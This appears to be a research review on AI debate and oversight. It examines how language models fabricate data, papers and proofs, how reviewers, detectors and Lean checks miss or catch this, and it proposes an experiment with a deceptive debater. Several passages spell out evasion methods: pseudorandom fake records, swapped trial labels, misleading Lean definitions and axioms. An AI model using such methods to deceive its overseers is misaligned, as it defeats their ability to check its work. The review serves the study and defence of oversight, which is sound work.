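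The comparison exaggerates the effect of having the data, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal requested them routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. Of the 137 spreadsheets from this later period, 59 (43%) contained false data. But these countries were not a random sample either, and one person judged which data were false. "False data" also included mistakes, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what seemed to be honest errors.

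Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet with 536 rows and 91 columns. He had already edited the trial it came from through five revisions, and the journal had published it. He found the copied blocks of data only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. Pasting in the blocks probably took far less time. In another trial, he missed repeated sequences until the fourth revision, when its authors said a medical student had made up the data. In some spreadsheets he found false data only on a second or third look, so the true rate was probably higher than 44%.

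Unreliable trials also reach the literature that a judge might consult. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) describes a screening of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. The screeners judged 95 of the trials (25%) too untrustworthy to include. That is close to the share of supporting papers that would have to be wrong to reverse the majority in Li and colleagues' example. That majority is therefore less secure than it looks, although an untrustworthy trial doesn't necessarily reach the wrong conclusion.

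### Datasets made by language models

Language models have made it faster to invent whole datasets. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that in 2023 a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4 and its data-analysis tool to create false clinical trial data that wrongly showed one surgical procedure was better than another. AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) quotes the researchers as wanting to show what someone could do "in a few minutes".

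Close inspection would have exposed that dataset as fabricated. According to AIPressRoom, the researchers acknowledged that an unnatural number of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8. Matthias Wjst argued in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, that producing a credible dataset is much more complicated than the news coverage suggested.

Taloni, Coco and colleagues, joined by Wjst, followed up with *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic tests on them, which found signs of fabrication 103 times. The signs included names that didn't match patients' sex, first visits on weekends, and almost no correlation between measurements that should have been related.

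The researchers wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these faults and had a customised version of the model create 12 more datasets. This time the same number of tests found only 14 signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had problems, even though their creators knew which tests to expect. But the tests became much less effective after one round of revision, and a fabricator can also run them and discard datasets until one passes.

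### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without doing any experiments. It invented the results and presented them in various persuasive ways, such as claiming extraordinary improvements. Three other models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper. The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real conference submissions. Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did best, with 67% passing the stricter threshold and 82% the more lenient one.

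Concerns about a paper's integrity didn't reliably lower its score. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper an acceptable score 26% to 52% of the time, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. Adding an explicit check for fabrication to the review made the panel raise more concerns, but the share of papers that passed the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%.

The reviewers also had to classify 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate, o3, flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. If 5% of submissions were fabricated, only about one in 11 flagged papers would be fake, and honest authors would bear most of the burden of investigating the rest.

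These reviewers were older models than the writer and saw only the finished paper. They could not run experiments or look at any code, so they were limited in the same way as Carlisle when he had no spreadsheets. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what a current model could find with better access.

Specialised detectors do better by examining the numbers in tables. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared papers about language technology that GPT-4o had fabricated with recent papers by people. It used a language model to score separately how predictable each table's headings and digits were. Fabricated papers more often combined predictable headings with unpredictable digits. Real tables also contained more of the arithmetic relations that arise when researchers compare methods.

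Given one fabricated and one real paper, the detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. This fell to 88.3% for papers by GPT-5.2, which the detector had not seen in training. Three doctoral students who looked at isolated tables were right about 66% of the time. But none of the fabricators was trying to fool this detector, and Taloni's experiment suggests that its advantage would shrink if they tried. Fabricated figures are also hard to detect. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found that existing image detectors fail on scientific figures unless retrained and transfer poorly from one image generator to another.

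### When fake data are perfect

These fabricators left traces because they didn't know in enough detail what real data look like. Suppose a fabricator did know, and had a program that draws patient records from exactly the distribution an honest trial would produce if the drug worked as falsely claimed. No test of the data alone could expose the fabrication, even with unlimited computation, because that honest trial would produce any given dataset with the same probability as the program. Making the data takes one run of the program per patient.

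Cryptography lets a dishonest debater describe a dataset that is too large to write out. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which turn a short secret key and a record number into digits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. When the opponent asks about record 7,241, the debater computes those digits and uses them in place of the program's random choices. It can do this for any of a trillion records, and it always gives the same answer for the same record. Cross-examining a saved copy of the debater wouldn't expose a contradiction, because a copy with the same key would give the same answers.

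All this requires the fabricator to know the true distribution, which is rare. Carlisle points out that in a randomised trial, the true distribution is known only for measurements taken before treatment. A spreadsheet with 49 columns also has 1,176 pairs of columns that might be related, and the fabricator has to get every visible relationship right because the opponent needs to find only one that is wrong. In this respect, invented data are harder to defend than an obfuscated argument, in which nearly everything the opponent might check is true.

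The fabricator can avoid most of this difficulty by starting with real data. Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, and 25 in each group recover. The fabricator picks five recovered patients from the control group and five unrecovered patients from the treatment group and swaps their group labels, which takes ten edits. The treatment group now has 30 recoveries and the control group has 20, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Every patient is real, and every relationship that doesn't involve the group labels is intact.

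### Checks that reach outside the argument

An opponent can replicate the trial, but would need about 190 new patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 40% recovery. The fabricator made only ten edits, so lying takes far less work than refuting here. But replicating the trial takes roughly as much work as doing the research honestly, and that work doesn't grow with the fabricator's skill, while the work of examining the data does.

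If the hospital keeps its own records, the opponent can do much better by choosing patients at random and comparing their labels in those records with the spreadsheet. If 10 of 100 labels are false, checking 20 patients gives the opponent a 90% chance of finding at least one false label.

In a larger trial, a smaller difference is enough for significance, so the fabricator can change a smaller fraction of the labels. In a trial of n patients like this one, the fabricator has to change about √n labels to reach significance, and the opponent needs about 2.3√n random checks for a 90% chance of finding one. For a million patients, that is 1,000 changes and 2,300 checks. Both numbers grow at the same rate, so the fabricator can't hide one false label among a million the way a debater can hide one false interval. Checking a label at a hospital still takes much longer than changing one in a spreadsheet,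 but a fabricator who wants a larger effect has to change more labels, which makes the false ones easier to find.

The opponent has to choose the patients after the debater has committed to its spreadsheet. Otherwise the debater would leave those patients' labels unaltered. The debater must also have no control over the hospital's records.

Random checks of patients don't expose selective reporting, since all the records are true, but records of how the researchers worked can expose it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could identify four kinds of methodological problem in research by automated "AI scientist" systems. The model's accuracy was close to chance when it had only the paper, and significantly better on all four when it also had the logs and code. The study recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code for any paper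 such a system produces.

A log helps only if the debater can't rewrite it, and a model that can fabricate a paper can probably fabricate a log. The computer that runs the experiment could keep the log instead, or a laboratory instrument could sign each reading, as in the protocol by Chiesa and colleagues. Announcing in advance which outcome will count similarly limits the debater, reducing the chance of a lucky result from 64% to 5% in the example with 20 outcomes.

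Purely computational experiments are easier to check. An opponent with the code and the original data can rerun them using about as much compute as the first run, as in the 2024 transcript protocol. Much machine-learning research is purely computational, though the largest training runs are too expensive for anyone to repeat routinely.

Rerunning an experiment doesn't expose an error that both runs share. A twelfth study with the badly calibrated monitor would probably agree with the other eleven, so the opponent should ask for a few measurements with a different monitor.

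## What do current AI systems show about making errors and locating them?

To measure how hard it is to find a false step, researchers need arguments in which someone has already found the false steps. Most of the data come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on which step is wrong.

### Knowing that a proof is wrong, and finding where

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores proof checkers in two ways. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a checker correctly calls valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires it to name the first wrong step of each invalid proof. Suppose 50 of 100 proofs are valid, and a checker classifies all 100 correctly but names the first wrong step in only 22 of the 50 invalid ones. Its binary accuracy is 100% and its exact accuracy is 72%.

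GPT-5.4's exact accuracy when judging proofs directly was 72% on 350 olympiad-style problems and 75% on 200 university-level ones. Wang and colleagues raised these to 81% and 84.5% by having the model split each step into smaller inferences and rate how suspicious each one looked. Their system then tested a few of the suspicious inferences more carefully, partly with Lean, because testing all of them would have taken too much computation. An honest debater could narrow its search in the same way.

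*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of known errors a model could locate in proofs. The errors were natural mistakes made by people or AI systems. In the baseline method, the model read the whole proof and listed its errors. In the other method, the model first rewrote the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and then checked each module separately.

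One olympiad solution shows why the modules help. It proved that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma relied on the stronger claim that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since {3, −5} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the model caught it when the two statements were side by side.

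| | Competition proofs | Research papers | First Proof answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 200 proofs by AI systems | 100 papers | 16 proofs by AI systems |
| How researchers knew the errors | Labels on every step | Authors' notes on later corrections | Reports by two or three expert referees |
| Model that looked for errors | GPT-5.4 mini, eight attempts | GPT-5.4 mini, eight attempts | GPT-5.5, one attempt |
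| Share of known errors located | About 90% | About 60% | 54% reading whole proofs, 66% using modules |

In First Proof, mathematicians contribute questions from their own research and referee the answers of AI systems. The project's figures are rough because the 16 proofs contained only 24 known errors.

Further attempts to find errors in the First Proof answers helped little. The share of errors found hardly rose from 54% with more readings of the whole proof, and with modules it rose only from 66% to 71%. If each reading had an independent 54% chance of finding each error, two readings would find 79% of them and five would find 98%. The model tends to miss the same errors every time, so an opponent can't count on finding them by using more computation on the same kind of search.

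A model that looks for errors also raises false alarms. One attempt with modules found about 16 of the 24 errors and made about five complaints that matched none of them. In recursive debate, a debater can lose by raising a single false alarm.

The 60% figure for research papers probably overstates how easy errors are to find, because the collection leaves out the hardest ones. It contains only errors that someone had already found and the authors had disclosed.

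### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Many natural mistakes are easy for their own author to recognise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a simple logical language that a computer can check (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). The models often wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

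A copy of the same model could find such an error by looking at each step separately, which takes work proportional to the number of steps. This wouldn't help with the argument that RSA-2048 is prime, where the false claim looks just like the true ones.

The hardest natural errors to find may be false statements about unfamiliar subjects. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid. A model reading whole proofs identified the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. The proofs whose errors it missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, and the model lacked the knowledge to detect them.

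Inventing a fact like that takes very little work, but an opponent may be able to refute it by looking it up. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that access to outside sources is by far the most widely proposed remedy for failures of the First Proof kind. Such access would help less when the fact is too new or obscure for any source to settle.

Some arguments about code can be searched for errors more mechanically. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) concerns loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a program repeats a loop. A model explains why its proposed invariants are enough to prove the program correct, then translates the key steps of the explanation into logical implications. Checking each implication automatically can show exactly which step fails, such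 as a claim that the variable j equals m + 1 when the loop ends. The model then uses this feedback to correct its invariants.

### Training models to play prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended one of the answers. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge at the end.

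The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates, penalizing it by (y − p)² when it gave probability p to a subclaim with truth value y (1 if true, 0 if false). They updated the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth batch, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

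Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the middle-sized model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

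Guan and Hou conclude that the players settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the prover learned almost nothing. Its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's, so it can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator. Guan and Hou also argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale, but none of their models was large enough to test this.

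Guan and Hou also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, so their game differed from the zero-sum one in the theorem. They acknowledge that they didn't build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their trees were too shallow for the cases where obfuscation should matter most. The experiment is evidence that the protocol is hard to train with small models and noisy rewards, but it isn't evidence about how hard hidden flaws are to find.

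### One sign error in 722 manuscripts

Mistakes by stronger models are more relevant. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

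According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this computation costs $100 to $1,000. They add that 14 other manuscripts needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

If the withdrawn manuscripts were typical, producing a natural mistake took about as much computation as producing a correct result. This is to be expected, since the mistakes arose in attempts to produce correct results. A dishonest debater could skip most of that computation because it doesn't need to solve the problem.

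Finding the sign error took less than a day, but that time doesn't measure the effort needed to locate it. Mathematicians and AI systems worldwide could read the manuscripts as soon as they appeared, and OpenAI hasn't said how much work went into finding the mistake. No one knows how many errors remain. Retraction Watch quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who suspects that more will turn up.

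### What a proof checker changes

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not.

Lean turns a proof into a fully detailed logical object, and a small program called the kernel checks that every part follows the rules. If a step fails, Lean reports where. The work of finding the first faulty step is roughly proportional to the length of the formal proof, although a single line can sometimes set off a long calculation. Long proofs can take considerable work to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and an attempt to check it described in Xena ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

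The larger obstacle for a dishonest debater is that Lean can't accept a proof of a false statement if its rules are consistent and the kernel applies them correctly. So the debater has to get Lean to accept something different from what the judge thinks it is accepting.

The easiest way is to misstate the theorem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all zero. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

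A dishonest debater would rather make the opposite mistake and state something true that only looks like the false claim. Suppose it has to show that its program never deletes files. It could define "input" to mean only strings of fewer than ten characters, then correctly prove that no input triggers a deletion. An opponent would have to find the problem in the definition, because every step of the proof is right.

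How much work that takes depends on how many definitions the statement needs. The two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy for an expert to check. But Xena discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The file that states it imports more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works, because a careless mistake would probably have made the theorem false. That evidence is much weaker if somebody chose the definitions to make a false claim provable.

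Some code also proves less than a reader might assume. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena reports no reason to think the other checks will fail. But anyone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

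In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute listed other ways to mislead. A proof can rely on an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or introduce variables with contradictory properties before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept any conclusion. A proof could also exploit a bug in Lean itself. Rute said such tricks had been rare so far.

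A tool called Comparator is meant to prevent several of these tricks. According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, the user supplies the theorem in a separate file and a list of permitted axioms, and can also run a second, independently written kernel. In a debate, the judge's side could write the theorem statement before the debater starts work, just as the bank could supply the random numbers for its loan model. Someone would still have to write the definitions, and in an unfamiliar field the debater may be the only one who can.

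Wang and colleagues try to measure automatically whether a formal statement matches the original. A language model scores how well the translation preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning, each from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

√(S_premises × S_conclusion) × S_overall

An otherwise perfect translation that drops half the premises scores √0.5, or about 0.71. The score helps detect accidental changes, but a dishonest debater could search for a mistranslation that the scoring model rates highly.

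They also point out that Lean can prove a correct conclusion while missing an error in the argument for it. If an argument goes from a to b and then to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was right. This would matter in a debate about the reasoning itself, such as Pfau's question of whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, but not to a judge who only wants to know whether c follows from a.

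### Why these figures don't give the ratio

The errors in these collections are natural mistakes that nobody selected for being hard to find. Their locations are unrelated to what an opponent is likely to miss, and are often places where the author was careless. A dishonest debater can instead write many drafts and keep one whose flaw a copy of itself can't locate.

The data also lack matched computation budgets for writing and checking proofs. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to check competition proofs by frontier models, and they don't report how much computation went into writing those proofs. Their checkers also had to decide whether a proof contained an error. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater already knows the conclusion is false, which should make the flaw somewhat easier to find.

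So the success rates could be misleading in either direction. An opponent that misses 40% of the known errors in research papers might do better if it knew which conclusions were false and had a larger budget, but it might do far worse against arguments designed to defeat it.

### A direct measurement

In the 2025 discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to build more datasets that try to probe obfuscated arguments. An experiment with such a dataset could compare construction cost and location cost like this:

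1. Choose questions that a model answers correctly almost every time, so that neither side is simply ignorant.
2. Give one copy of the model a budget of C tokens to argue for a wrong answer, and reward it if a second copy can't find a false step. Every discarded draft counts towards C.
3. Tell the second copy that the conclusion is false and ask it to name a false step. Give it a budget of C tokens, then 2C, 4C and so on.
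4. Record L, the smallest budget with which it succeeds on 99% of the arguments. Then repeat the experiment with larger values of C.

The researchers need to know which steps are false. Questions about a long computation are convenient for this, because the researchers can run the computation and record every intermediate result, but the debaters cannot run code.

How L grows with C matters more than a single ratio, since an honest debater could probably be given twice the liar's budget. The table shows two invented outcomes.

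| Construction budget C | L if it stays proportional to C | L if it grows with the square of C |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 40,000 tokens | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| 160,000 tokens | 320,000 | 5.12 million |

Both start with a ratio of 2. In the last row the ratio is still 2 in one case but 32 in the other.

The researchers should also give the second copy arguments with natural mistakes, and correct arguments into which they have inserted one false step. If it finds these flaws much more easily than those in the deliberately misleading arguments, existing benchmarks underestimate the problem. The researchers can also ask a saved copy of the first debater where the flaw in its argument is. If the saved copy can identify the flaw, the debater planted it. Otherwise, the argument may be obfuscated in the original sense, and the researchers can test this further by showing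 the second copy each step separately.

To test whether debate works despite such arguments, the experiment also needs judges and some debates in which the answer is true. Barnes favoured well-informed, well-trained people who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted to know whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. A test of significance can require so many debates that each has to be cheap and shallow. For example, researchers would need about 1,470 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 65%.

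Her standard makes serious failures easier to see. If a method gives the wrong answer one time in five, 20 careful debates have a 99% chance of producing at least one wrong verdict. Showing that a method is very reliable takes longer, because it takes 299 debates without a wrong verdict to establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

Based on their experience, Guan and Hou recommend confirming that the judge's verdicts are consistent and that the subclaims bear on the main claim before testing for obfuscation. Otherwise, a debater whose argument is merely incoherent might seem to be hiding its flaw well.

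The experiment should also include a few arguments that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. The second copy should fail on these at any realistic budget. If it seems to succeed, something is wrong with the scoring.
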